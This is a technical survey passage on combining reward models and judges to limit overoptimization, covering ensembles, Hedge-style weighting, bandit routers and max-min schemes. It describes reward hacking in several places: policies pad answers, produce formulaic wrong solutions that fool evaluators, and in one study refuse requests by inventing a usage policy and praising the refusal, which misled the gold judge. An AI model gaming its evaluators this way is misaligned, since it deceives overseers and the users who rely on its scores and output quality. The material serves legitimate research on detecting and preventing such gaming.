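Five different reward models can all miss such a fault. Suppose each has learned that longer summaries are slightly better, and they add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per hundred characters. In training data where lengths differ by twenty characters, the effect is small and roughly right. But a policy that adds 150 characters gains 1.5 points under the mean, 1.2 under the minimum, and about 1.3 under the mean minus the standard deviation, so none of these rules would discourage it, even if the extra text is padding. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly explain the shared faults by noting that ensembles can estimate their own uncertainty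 well near the boundary between preferred and rejected examples, but that far from the training data, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Why the result was gloomier than that of Coste and colleagues

Two months earlier, Coste and colleagues had reported that ensembles of reward models differing only in their fine-tuning seed could nearly eliminate overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues used more varied ensembles, which should have made success easier, and still saw failures. The most likely reason is that they trained their reward models on human preferences, which have consistent biases that every model can learn. Coste and colleagues had trained theirs on a gold model's labels, with some flipped at random.

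The measurements also differed. Coste and colleagues relied on the gold model's score, which can't reveal a fault that the gold model shares with the evaluators. They measured quality at each KL divergence during a training run. Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty, because a policy partway through a run may not yet have fully exploited its evaluators.

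On the other hand, Coste and colleagues used up to 12,500 draws in their best-of-n tests, compared with 64 in the other study. They also found some overoptimization in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, so the two studies differ less in their results than in their conclusions.

Both studies used models that are small by current standards, and size seems to matter. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training, each with a new reward model trained on preferences between the latest policy's outputs. With 70-million-parameter reward models, optimizing the mean of all the reward models so far was no better than optimizing the newest one alone. The older ones had not been trained on outputs like the current policy's, which may be why they added little. With 160-million-parameter reward models, optimizing the mean and optimizing the minimum both worked substantially better. By the fourth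 round, both came close to the best method, which trained one reward model on the preferences from every round. Some overoptimization remained with every design.

### Four evaluators and a late collapse

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a mixture of language models as evaluators. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. An evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes". At first, the evaluator was the current version of the model being trained. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly as fast as in training with the correct answers.

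Then they kept training long after accuracy had leveled off. The reward went on rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic and disconnected from the problems, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

To see whether a mixture would prevent this, they averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed copies of a Llama, a SmolLM and a Mistral model. The reward became noticeably smoother, but the late collapse still happened. The policy again learned to produce formulaic wrong solutions, and this time most of the evaluators gave them high scores.

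An average of logarithms penalizes a single low score more than an ordinary average does, which makes the failure more informative. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is about 75%, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of 31%. A policy trained on this reward therefore gains most by raising its lowest score. However, the evaluators were small models, and one of them was the policy itself, so a panel of stronger and more independent evaluators might have held up longer.

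Giving the evaluator a few correct answers did more to keep accuracy stable than adding three evaluators. In the single-evaluator setup, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer into the evaluator's prompt for some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when 10% of the problems had answers, and fell only slightly when 1% did. The policy had no information about which problems these were, so it could not restrict its formulaic solutions to the others.

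### Delayed failure and prevented failure

If Rentschler and Roberts had stopped when accuracy leveled off, even the single evaluator would have looked safe. A defense can keep quality from falling however long optimization continues, or only make it peak later, and we can't tell which from a run that ends before the peak.

The best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues, gold score = d(α − βd), shows how large the delay can be. Suppose α is 1, and β, which sets how fast the losses grow, is 0.25 for a single evaluator and 0.125 for a mixture.

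| | Single evaluator | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at 22,000 draws | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| Highest gold score | 1 | 2 |
| Draws at the peak | about 150 | about 24 million |

In an experiment that stopped at 22,000 draws, the single evaluator would be far past its peak and the mixture would still be improving. The mixture's highest score would be twice the single evaluator's, but that wouldn't show that the mixture prevents overoptimization, because under this formula only a β of zero rules out a later fall. The best-of-n tests in which Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization stopped at 12,500 draws.

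A mixture delays failure when it keeps common kinds of bad answer from winning but still overrates a rarer kind. Suppose one evaluator overrates a kind of bad answer that appears once in a hundred draws, and all the evaluators overrate another kind that appears once in 10,000. Averaging may keep the first kind from winning, but a search through tens of thousands of answers will usually find the second. To prevent failure, the mixture has to rank good answers above every bad one that optimization can reach. Shrinking an error isn't enough if the bad answer still ranks first, because best-of-n will pick it whenever it appears, just as it would with a single evaluator.

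### Every panel from five judges

Adding evaluators to a panel changes both its size and its membership, so comparing one large panel with one small one can't separate the two effects. In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab therefore tested all 31 panels that five reward models can form: five single judges, ten pairs, ten triples, five groups of four, and the full set. For each problem, they averaged the results of all panels of the same size.

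A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems. The experiment used 120 of the problems to fit the aggregation rules, 80 to try to certify a limit on the error, and the remaining 120 for testing. Smaller searches used the first 2, 4, 8 or 16 of the same answers, so every panel had the same options.

With 32 answers to choose from, the full panel beat single judges by 2.8 points at picking correct answers (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It more clearly reduced score inflation, which is how much the score overstates the quality of the chosen answer. On a scale where a wrong answer is worth 0 and a right one 1, the full panel reduced inflation by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139).

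The comparison with CARE described earlier came from this audit. None of the rules in the audit picked reliably better answers than the plain mean. The largest gain, 0.8 points, had an interval from −1.7 to 4.2. The single judge that looked best on separate data did 2.5 points worse than the mean, which is also within the noise, but it inflated scores by 0.104 more than the mean did. Covariance weights were the only alternative that didn't inflate scores more than the mean.

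All the rules missed most of the possible gain. Selecting by the mean gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the test problems, although a correct answer was available on 36.7%. Better combinations of the same five scores might recover some of that difference, but the judges themselves may also be at fault.

An earlier audit in the same paper used a held-out reward model as the standard and two small models to write the answers. Using four judges instead of one cut score inflation by 33% for one model and 46% for the other. The quality shortfall relative to the best available answer fell by only 10% and 16%. The four judges had an effective number of about 1.5. The audit tested only one panel of four, so the gains could partly reflect which judges were on that panel.

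The all-panels audit covers one kind of task and one weak answer-writing model. Three of the five judges were versions of the same DeBERTa model. Above all, the answer-writing model was never trained on the scores, so the audit can't show how long a model could train against a panel before overfitting to it. The audit does support using several judges to choose among a few dozen answers.

### Mixtures with a missing evaluator

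In some image-generation experiments, a mixture succeeded in part and the remaining fault was easy to see. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image model with two rewards. HPS predicts which images people prefer, and GDino uses an object detector to check whether an image matches its prompt. Training on HPS alone produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. Training on GDino alone produced simple scenes centered on the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores. Training on both gave steadier and more moderate gains.

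But Hong and colleagues found images with duplicated limbs, distorted objects and merged bodies under every combination of rewards they examined. To find out why, they assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had such artifacts and one that did not. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, about the rate expected by chance. GDino gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Reweighting these two rewards could hardly have fixed a fault that neither detected reliably.

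They therefore added a third evaluator, a vision-language model with a prompt tuned on about 200 example images to detect artifacts. It preferred the clean image in 80% of the pairs. The table gives the results on a separate benchmark, WISE, whose overall score is weighted 70% toward consistency with the prompt, 20% toward realism and 10% toward aesthetics.

| Rewards used in training | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
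|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| GDino | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.329 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.379 |
| HPS, GDino and artifact detector | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.401 |

The mixture of two rewards did better overall than either one alone, and adding the detector improved realism but made aesthetics somewhat worse. The detector was useful because it measured something the two rewards missed. A third preference model that missed the same thing would probably have improved realism much less.

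*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports a similar sequence with more recent models. A reward for faithfulness to the prompt improved the images but also encouraged adding objects that made the requested ones easier to recognize. Adding a constraint reward, switched on or off according to the prompt's intent, raised the win rate as judged by Gemini-3.5-flash. The gain was 7.1 percentage points with one preference model in the mixture and 4.9 with another.

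An inspection of 205 remaining failures then revealed two new faults. The policy added unrequested garbled text and replaced the requested art styles with cinematic photorealism. A further reward targeted these two faults, and the resulting model performed about as well overall as the one before it. A final model derived from both did better than either, with win rates of 66.0% and 62.6%.

### When the held-out judge fails too

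These experiments rely on a held-out evaluator to expose overoptimization, which works only if that evaluator doesn't share the flaw being exploited. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges, the policy got high scores by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then adding an assessment that its own refusal was appropriate. The gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated these answers highly even though its instructions included a rule meant to prevent such manipulation.

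The trick also worked on a public benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and ranked above several frontier models. GPT-4.1 played no part in the training, but OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b, so the two may share some weaknesses. The training judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so they probably inherited some of its faults.

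The usual warning sign, a growing gap between the training and held-out scores, was therefore missing. Using a stronger judge from another model family, as Yang and colleagues did, makes shared faults less likely but can't rule them out. Liu and colleagues discovered the trick by reading the answers.

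## Weights that follow each evaluator's past accuracy

A mixture with fixed weights gives an evaluator the same weight even after the policy has learned to exploit its errors, as happened with GPT-4o-mini in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. A developer who learns the true quality of some outputs during the run, for instance from human labels, can shift weight away from evaluators that have been wrong. The standard method is *Hedge*, also called the exponential-weights algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1997.

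### The Hedge algorithm

Hedge starts with equal weights for N evaluators. In each round, the developer finds out the truth about some output and gives every evaluator a loss between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the evaluators compare two answers, and the loss is 1 for preferring the worse answer and 0 for preferring the better one. The weights then change to

new w_i = w_i·exp(−η·loss_i) / Σ_j w_j·exp(−η·loss_j).

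The positive number η is the *learning rate*. With η = 0.69, each mistake halves an evaluator's weight before the division that makes the weights sum to one again. Here are three evaluators after a few rounds:

| Evaluator | Mistakes | Before dividing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 1/7 |
| C | 2 | 1/4 | 2/7 |

Only the total number of mistakes matters, so an early mistake lowers an evaluator's weight as much as a recent one. The weights have the same form as those of the soft minimum, with an evaluator's total past loss in place of its score for the current answer and 1/η in place of the temperature.

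Developers who have numerical outcomes often use the squared difference between an evaluator's score and the outcome as the loss. But an evaluator that scores every answer 0.2 too low would then lose weight even though it ranks the answers perfectly. Losses based on comparisons between two answers avoid this problem.

*Regret* measures how well the weights did. It is the weighted average of the evaluators' losses, added up over all rounds, minus the total loss of the best single evaluator. If there are T rounds and η = √(8 ln N / T), then

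regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi give this version in their 2006 textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. With five evaluators and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.113 and the bound is about 28, or 0.028 a round. With 100 rounds, the bound is 0.09 a round, which is larger than the difference in accuracy between many pairs of evaluators, so the guarantee is of little use to a developer with a hundred labels.

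The proof follows the sum of the weights before any division, which starts at N. If the best evaluator's total loss is L*, its own weight ends at exp(−ηL*), so the sum ends at least that high. In a round where the weighted average loss is ℓ, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma shows that the sum shrinks to at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value. If these average losses add up to L, the sum therefore ends no higher than N·exp(−ηL + η²T/8). Putting the two limits together and taking logarithms gives

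L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is large when the weights move too slowly toward the best evaluator, and the second is large when they change too much after single rounds. The recommended η makes the two terms equal.

The bound covers the weighted average of the evaluators' losses, while a developer cares about the loss of the combined score. With squared error, the bound also holds for the combined score, because the error of an average is never larger than the average of the errors. With right-or-wrong comparisons, a weighted vote can make up to twice as many mistakes as the evaluators make on weighted average.

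### What the bound promises and leaves out

The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the losses, because the proof makes no assumption about where they come from. Simpler methods can fail against such an adversary. Suppose a developer always relies on whichever of two evaluators has made fewer mistakes, and an adversary makes that evaluator wrong and the other right in every round. After 1,000 rounds, the developer has made 1,000 mistakes, although one of the evaluators has made at most 500. Over any 1,000 rounds, Hedge's total loss is at most 19 more than the better evaluator's. This matters in training because optimizing a policy for high scores tends to find the mistakes of the evaluator with the most weight.

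However, the comparison is with the best evaluator on the outputs that the policy actually produced. If the developer had used that evaluator alone, the policy would have learned to produce different outputs, and the evaluator might have done much worse on them. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) explicitly states the guarantee for an adversary that fixes all the rewards in advance. A policy under training doesn't meet this assumption, because its next outputs depend on the current weights.

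Low regret also doesn't mean that the best evaluator is accurate. If all five evaluators prefer the worse answer in every round, Hedge and the best evaluator both have a total loss of 1,000, so the regret is zero even though the policy gets steadily worse. The weights don't change either, because equal losses shrink them all by the same factor, which cancels when each weight is divided by their sum.

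Weights can show such a failure if they don't have to sum to one. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) combines human comparisons of models with an LLM judge's predictions and gives the judge a separate weight for each pair of models. In simulations, the average weight approached one for a perfect judge and zero for an uninformative one. A weight of zero leaves only the human feedback, whereas Hedge has no such fallback unless the developer adds one to the mixture.

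### How the hedge can undo itself

Averaging protects against one evaluator's errors only while several evaluators have substantial weight, but Hedge tends to concentrate the weight on one. The table shows this for five evaluators at η = 0.113, where four have made the same number of mistakes and the fifth has made fewer.

| Extra mistakes by each of the other four | Weight of each relative to the leader | Leader's share of all the weight |
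|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 44% |
| 20 | 10% | 71% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 98.6% |
| 100 | 0.001% | more than 99.99% |

Fifty extra mistakes in 1,000 rounds is a difference of five percentage points in accuracy. If the judges erred independently and were right 85% and 80% of the time, the most accurate weighted vote would give the weaker judge about 80% as much weight as the stronger one. Hedge gives it 0.3% as much because it is designed to match the best single evaluator. A slightly worse evaluator does not help with that, even though it is nearly as good as the leader for averaging out errors.

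Once the leader has nearly all the weight, the policy is again optimizing against a single evaluator. If it finds a flaw there, the leader begins to make mistakes and lose weight, but recovery takes time. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, bound the number of rounds that a more accurate rater needs to overtake one with more weight, for an algorithm similar to Hedge. The bound is

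ln(ratio of their weights) / (learning rate × difference in loss per round).

Under Hedge, the number of rounds an evaluator needs to catch up with the leader is the accumulated gap divided by the rate at which it closes. An evaluator that is 50 mistakes behind and now makes 0.1 fewer mistakes per round than the leader needs 500 rounds. If it is 200 behind, it needs 2,000 rounds, and the run may end before then.

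One remedy is a weight floor, which replaces w_i with (1 − γ)w_i + γ/N. With γ = 0.1 and five evaluators, each gets at least 2% of the total weight. In the case of the 50 extra mistakes, this adds about 4 to the total loss over 1,000 rounds. In the worst case, where the leader is always right and the others are always wrong, it adds 80. The floor also keeps a broken evaluator in the mixture indefinitely, and even at 2% weight, an enormous error can change which answer wins. If the floor applies only to the weights in use, and the algorithm keeps updating the original weights, an evaluator that has fallen far behind recovers no faster than it would without the floor.

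*Fixed share*, introduced by Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth in 1998, builds the floor into the update. After each Hedge step, every weight becomes (1 − α)w_i + α/N, and the next step starts from these new weights. This keeps every evaluator's weight high enough to recover. Regret is now measured against a developer who switched to the best evaluator at the right moments. For five evaluators, 1,000 rounds and two switches, the best settings are α = 0.002 and η = 0.39, and the regret is at most about 98. An evaluator at the bottom can overtake the leader in about 200 rounds if it makes 0.1 fewer mistakes per round, however long it was behind. If one evaluator stays best throughout, the guarantee is weaker than plain Hedge's, with a bound of about 58 at these settings compared with 28. Fixed share also concentrates the weights faster than plain Hedge while one evaluator is ahead, because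 its learning rate is higher.

A lower learning rate keeps the weights closer to equal but shifts weight away from a bad evaluator more slowly. *From Many Models, One* (2025), which applies Hedge to economic forecasts, points out that a constant rate adapts poorly over arbitrarily long periods. It also uses versions in which the rate decreases over time or adjusts to the losses. With these versions, the developer doesn't need to know T in advance, which is convenient because training runs often stop early or continue longer than planned.

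### Aiming for the best mixture

Another response is to have the algorithm try to match the best fixed mixture of evaluators instead of the best single evaluator. Suppose evaluator A overrates long answers by 0.1, evaluator B underrates them by 0.3, and both are right about short ones. Hedge with squared error eventually gives A nearly all the weight and keeps A's bias, but a mixture with weights of 3/4 on A and 1/4 on B cancels the biases exactly.

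The *exponentiated gradient* method finds such weights. It uses the same multiplicative update as Hedge, but replaces each evaluator's own loss with the rate at which the mixture's loss would rise if that evaluator had more weight. In the example, the weights stop moving at 3/4 and 1/4 because the mixture makes no errors there. An evaluator with large errors can keep its weight as long as those errors offset another evaluator's. This cancellation depends on the current outputs, so the old weights can stop working if training changes how the evaluators' biases relate to one another.

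Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, also compare their weights with the best fixed combination in hindsight, and prove that the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. They combine a large LLM judge that has broad knowledge with a small model trained on human ratings for the task, which is better calibrated but may fail on unfamiliar inputs. People label only some of the outputs, and those labels update the weights.

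Ghari and colleagues tested the mixture on the quality of generated images, with human labels for 10% of the samples. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.257 for the judge, 0.315 for the small model and 0.336 for the mixture. The improvement over the judge is much larger than chance would plausibly explain, but they give no interval for the improvement over the small model. They also didn't compare the mixture with a plain average of the two evaluators, so part of the benefit may come simply from having a second evaluator. They didn't train a policy against the mixture in this test.

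### Human raters who want more weight

Evaluators in a mixture can also be people, who may care how much influence they have. Hao and Duan study raters who report the probability that one answer is better and whose weights then shrink according to their squared error. They prove that Hedge can reward exaggeration. If the learning rate η is 1 and a rater believes the probability is 80%, reporting 90% gives the highest expected weight after that round. Because weight falls exponentially with squared error, a nearly exact report keeps disproportionately more weight, which can justify risking a larger error. With η = 0.113, the best report is 81%, so the incentive to exaggerate is weak at the learning rates used in long runs.

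Hao and Duan's alternative multiplies each weight by 1 − α·loss. The expected weight then depends only on the expected squared error, which an honest report minimizes. The regret bound for this rule is three times as large as Hedge's. Methods in the style of Dawid–Skene estimate reliability without knowing the true outcomes, but they tend to reward raters for agreeing with the majority. Hao and Duan prove that the regret can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their scheme needs true outcomes, such as delayed readings from road sensors that show whether a predicted traffic jam happened.

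### Feedback on one evaluator at a time

Hedge needs a loss for every evaluator in every round. These losses are usually easy to get with human labels, because one can use a single label to check every evaluator that scored the answer. They are harder to get if running every evaluator is too expensive, or if the feedback is the effect of training on one evaluator's scores, because nobody can observe what training on the other evaluators' scores would have done.

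Problems of this kind are called *multi-armed bandits*, after a gambler choosing among slot machines who sees only the payout of the machine just played. The algorithm has to balance using the evaluator that looks best against trying others that might be better. *EXP3*, a bandit version of Hedge, draws one evaluator at random according to the weights and divides its loss by the probability of drawing it. If an evaluator has a loss of 0.5 and EXP3 picks it a tenth of the time, EXP3 records a loss of 5 when it picks that evaluator and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct 0.5.

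These corrected losses are right on average but vary a lot, so learning is slower. The usual regret bound for N evaluators over T rounds is √(2TN ln N), which is about 127 for five evaluators and 1,000 rounds, compared with 28 when every evaluator gets feedback. Some versions of EXP3 also mix in a uniform distribution so that the correction never divides by a very small probability. *Not-a-Bandit* (2025) reports that Hedge and its variants, which use full feedback, did better than bandit methods in a related problem, choosing among small models that draft text for a larger one.

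Mendonça, Rei and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning Meets Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested both kinds of algorithm with human ratings. They weighted translation systems instead of evaluators, but the arithmetic is the same. For each of five language pairs, 10 to 22 systems translated up to 1,997 passages from a 2019 competition, and the algorithms used human scores to update the systems' weights. The researchers checked whether the systems with the most weight were those ranked highest in the competition's official results.

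With exponential weights, the three systems with the largest weights for English to German matched the official top three by round 500. EXP3's final top three included only one of them. The comparison favors exponential weights, which used ratings for all 22 systems in each round, while EXP3 used a rating for only one. The method never converged on the official winner for this pair, probably because the competition adjusted for differences between raters and the weights were based on unadjusted scores.

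Missing ratings caused more trouble than the choice of algorithm. For French to German, people had rated only 23.5% of the translations. Mendonça and colleagues tried three substitutes for a missing rating: zero, the system's own average so far, and the score from COMET, an automatic metric trained on human ratings from earlier years. With COMET scores, exponential weights ranked the official winner first at every checkpoint from round 10 onward. With zeros, the winner reached first place only at the end, and with averages it never did. In their setup, a higher rating raises a system's weight, so a zero treats an unrated translation as the worst possible one.

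But COMET, an automatic metric, supplied more than three quarters of the feedback for that pair. If a mixture weighted evaluators by their agreement with COMET, those that share its mistakes would get more weight. In this experiment, the translations already existed and no system was learning to raise its COMET score.

### LASeR

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) applied bandit selection to reward models, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with four 7-billion-parameter reward models. For each batch of 16 prompts, the Llama model generated 30 answers per prompt, and a bandit chose one reward model to rank them. *LASeR* then trained the Llama model on pairs of better and worse answers using *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other without a separate reinforcement-learning step.

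The bandit, called LinUCB, takes the content of the prompts into account. It describes each batch by a list of numbers c, the average of the policy's internal representations of the prompts, and picks the reward model k with the highest value of

c·θ_k + α√(cᵀA_k⁻¹c).

The first term predicts how useful model k will be, using θ_k, which is learned from earlier batches. The second term is large when the bandit has seldom tried model k on similar prompts, as recorded in the matrix A_k, and the constant α controls how much the bandit explores. Within a batch, one reward model has all the weight, so the models are mixed only over the course of training.

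The table gives the average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks.

| How the reward models were used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of all four scores | 73.65% |
| Average with multiplicative weights, updated after each batch | 74.05% |
| One chosen at random for each batch | 74.74% |
| The best one on a public leaderboard | 74.87% |
| Pairs on which the four agreed most | 75.41% |
| LASeR | 76.32% |

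LASeR beat the score average by 2.67 points. On open-ended requests, an LLM judge preferred LASeR's answers 72.69% of the time over those of the score average. Training also took half as long because only one reward model scored each batch.

The score average was a weak baseline, though. Each reward was the log-probability that a reward model assigned to an answer, and Nguyen and colleagues apparently averaged these without rescaling them. They acknowledge that averaging is sensitive to differences in absolute scores, so they added a comparison with a method based on agreement. The gain over that method was 0.91 points. Over five runs, it was clear on two of the benchmarks and within the noise on the third. Differences in scale may also explain why the multiplicative weights, the closest method here to a Hedge-weighted mixture, did worse than picking a reward model at random.

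### Whether training loss tracks accuracy

LASeR uses no human labels. After each batch, the feedback to the bandit is the policy's own training loss with the sign reversed, so a reward model gets credit when the policy fits its preferences well. For a pair of answers, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β(r_preferred − r_other)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

Here r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer is under the current policy than under the previous version, and β is a constant. The loss is low when the policy separates the two answers. On the reasoning tasks, Nguyen and colleagues added a second term, which is low when the policy gives the preferred answer a high probability.

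They argue that informative and consistent rankings are easier to learn from, but consistent mistakes are easy to learn too. Suppose one reward model always scores the longer answer higher, while another gives higher scores to answers with sound reasoning. The policy can raise its score on the first just by writing more. If the quantity inside σ reaches 2 for the first and 0.2 for the second, their losses are 0.13 and 0.60, and the bandit will select the length-biased reward model more often. This feedback can therefore steer training toward the evaluator that is easiest to exploit.

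Nguyen and colleagues report that even before this training, the policy usually gives good answers a slightly higher probability than bad ones, which should make correct preferences easier to fit and so help with the second term. However, the DPO loss measures change from the previous policy, so this initial advantage cancels out. At the start of each iteration, the loss on every pair is log 2 (about 0.69), whichever answer the reward model prefers. Later in the iteration, a reward model gets more credit if its preferences match those the policy has just learned, right or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the bandit could wrongly favor a reward model built on the same model as the policy.

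Some evidence suggests that the signal tracks accuracy on ordinary data. After training on open-ended requests, the bandit chose reward models for a benchmark with known answers, and its choices were more accurate than any single reward model. It chose one reward model about half the time for mathematics and chose others more often for creative writing, in line with the reward models' benchmark results.

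Nguyen and colleagues also tried replacing the training loss with a signal based on correct answers, which gave the bandit credit when the preferred answer was right and the other was wrong. Average accuracy fell from 76.24% to 73.87%, lower than with random selection. They conclude that training loss is the more effective signal. The drop may have occurred because the new signal can't distinguish between reward models when both answers in a pair are right or both are wrong, and many pairs may be like that. The result therefore doesn't show that accuracy is the wrong thing to follow.

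### Routers that learn from human labels

Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, tested the signal more directly. They replayed 2,939 pairs of answers with human labels during DPO training, had each method choose one of four reward models to label each pair, and counted how often the chosen model was right. They kept only pairs that at least one of the four models got right, so always choosing correctly would have scored 100%.

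| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 84.5% |
| LASeR | 85.5% |
| Majority vote of all four | 85.6% |
| Wu and Lu's bandit, using training loss only | 85.7% |
| The best single reward model | 87.7% |
| The same bandit, comparing losses on the same pair | 87.7% |
| Router trained on human labels only | 87.9% |
| Router and bandit combined | 88.2% |

Using training loss to choose reward models beat random choice by only about one point. Part of the problem is that some pairs are easy for the policy whichever reward model labels them, so a reward model can earn credit by being assigned easy pairs. To remove this effect, Wu and Lu computed the loss that each reward model's label would have produced on the same pair. They gave the chosen model credit only if its loss was no higher than the average. This raised accuracy by two points without any human labels, but it required running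 all four reward models.

The comparison also shows that the signal measures whether a reward model agrees with the policy. Each reward model prefers one of the two answers, so a pair can produce only two different losses, and the lower one comes from preferring the answer that the policy has been moving toward. This works while the policy is improving, but if the policy began to exploit a flaw, the signal would favor the reward models that score the exploit highly. The replay used a fixed set of answers, so it couldn't test that case.

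Wu and Lu's full method, BayesianRouter, gets most of its accuracy from human labels. Before training, a small model learns from about 50,000 labeled pairs which reward model is likely to be right about each kind of pair, and this gives the bandit its starting estimates. During training, the bandit uses *Thompson sampling*. It represents its uncertainty about each reward model's usefulness with a bell curve, draws one value from each curve, and picks the reward model with the highest draw. An evaluator with little evidence has a wide curve, so it still gets chosen sometimes. Wu and Lu found that LinUCB often settled on a single reward model after a few batches, a form of weight collapse which they attribute to scarce feedback and similar prompts.

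In full training runs, BayesianRouter did better than each individual reward model on all five benchmarks. On school mathematics, for example, it reached 75.7%, compared with 74.5% for the best reward model and 74.2% for a majority vote. LASeR scored below the majority vote on all five. Nguyen and colleagues had found that LASeR scored above their ensembles, but a majority vote isn't affected by differences in scale, and the two studies used different reward models.

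The router's advantage depends heavily on familiar data. On new pairs from a dataset it had learned from, it chose a correct reward model 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single one. On a different benchmark, the figures were 87.9% and 87.7%. Online feedback was meant to correct this, but in the replay it added only 0.3 points, or about nine pairs. Human labels on the policy's current outputs would be a more reliable correction, if the developer can afford them.

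In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an LLM agent reads descriptions of the available reward models and picks one for each question, without using any feedback. It can also search for new reward models online or write code that checks an answer. In a test on about 400 questions with 50 reward models to choose from, an agent based on GPT-5.1 succeeded on 90.4% of questions, compared with 87.2% for the best single reward model (a difference of 13 questions) and 78.4% for random choice.

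Averaging the scores of the best two reward models gave 87.4%, and averaging all 50 gave 51.5%. Some of that decline may come from the test, which required the right answer to outscore the other three by a clear margin. An average can rank the right answer first and still fail if the reward models disagree enough to shrink that margin. The reward models also scored on different scales, which could have contributed.

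The agent's only information about past accuracy comes from the descriptions. Feng and colleagues note that these descriptions can be out of date, for example when a model is still described as the best available, and that someone could manipulate the agent's choice with a misleading description. Training doesn't correct such mistakes, because the agent's choices don't depend on how well earlier ones turned out.

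## Weights that respond to the model being trained

Hedge lowers an evaluator's weight when its scores turn out to be wrong, so the weight measures trust in the evaluator. Other training methods raise an evaluator's weight when the policy scores badly with it. A higher weight then puts more pressure on the policy to improve at whatever that evaluator measures.

### Trust and pressure

Suppose two evaluators score the accuracy of medical answers from 0 to 1. Every answer in a batch gets 0.9 from evaluator A and 0.3 from evaluator B, and both start with a weight of one half. A simple pressure rule multiplies each weight by exp(−score) and rescales the results to sum to one. A trust rule requires the true quality of the answers. The table uses Hedge as the trust rule, with squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 1.

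| True quality of the answers | Evaluator at fault | B's weight under pressure | B's weight under trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A, which overrates them | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | B, which underrates them | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The pressure rule gives the same result in both rows because it uses only the scores. Raising B's weight is right when the answers are bad, but when they are good, it pushes the policy to score well with a broken evaluator, perhaps by giving up good answers.

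Lowering an evaluator's weight as its scores rise can help against gaming without any human labels. If a policy exploits a flaw in one evaluator, that evaluator then counts for less. But this works only if some other evaluator gives the exploit a low score. The rule also lowers an evaluator's weight when the policy has really improved on what it measures, because the scores rise in both cases.

### A game between the policy and the weights

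Let J_i(π) be the average score that evaluator i gives to the outputs of policy π. Pressure rules often aim to solve

max over policies π, min over weights w, of Σ w_i·J_i(π).

For any policy, the weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the evaluator with the lowest average score. The solution is therefore the policy whose lowest average score is as high as possible, called the *max-min* solution. To look for it, the algorithm alternates between training the policy on the current mixture and updating the weights:

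new w_i proportional to w_i·exp(−η·J_i(π)).

This is Hedge's update with the policy's average score in place of the evaluator's loss.

As an example, take a policy that can answer in detail or briefly, and two evaluators with different aims:

| | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Brief answer | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With equal weights, a detailed answer scores 0.7 and a brief one 0.5. A policy trained on the plain mean will always answer in detail and average 0.4 for conciseness. The max-min solution is to give each kind of answer half the time, which averages 0.6 with both evaluators.

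Like the minimum rule, the max-min solution depends on the evaluators' scales. If every completeness score were one point higher, conciseness would always have the lower average, and the max-min policy would give only brief answers.

### Why training can cycle

In the example, the two kinds of answer tie when conciseness has a weight of 2/3. With less weight on conciseness, the best policy always answers in detail, and with more it always answers briefly. If the policy fully adapts after each update and η is 1, the weight on conciseness goes 0.50, 0.65, 0.77, 0.65, 0.77 and so on, and the policy keeps switching between the two kinds of answer.

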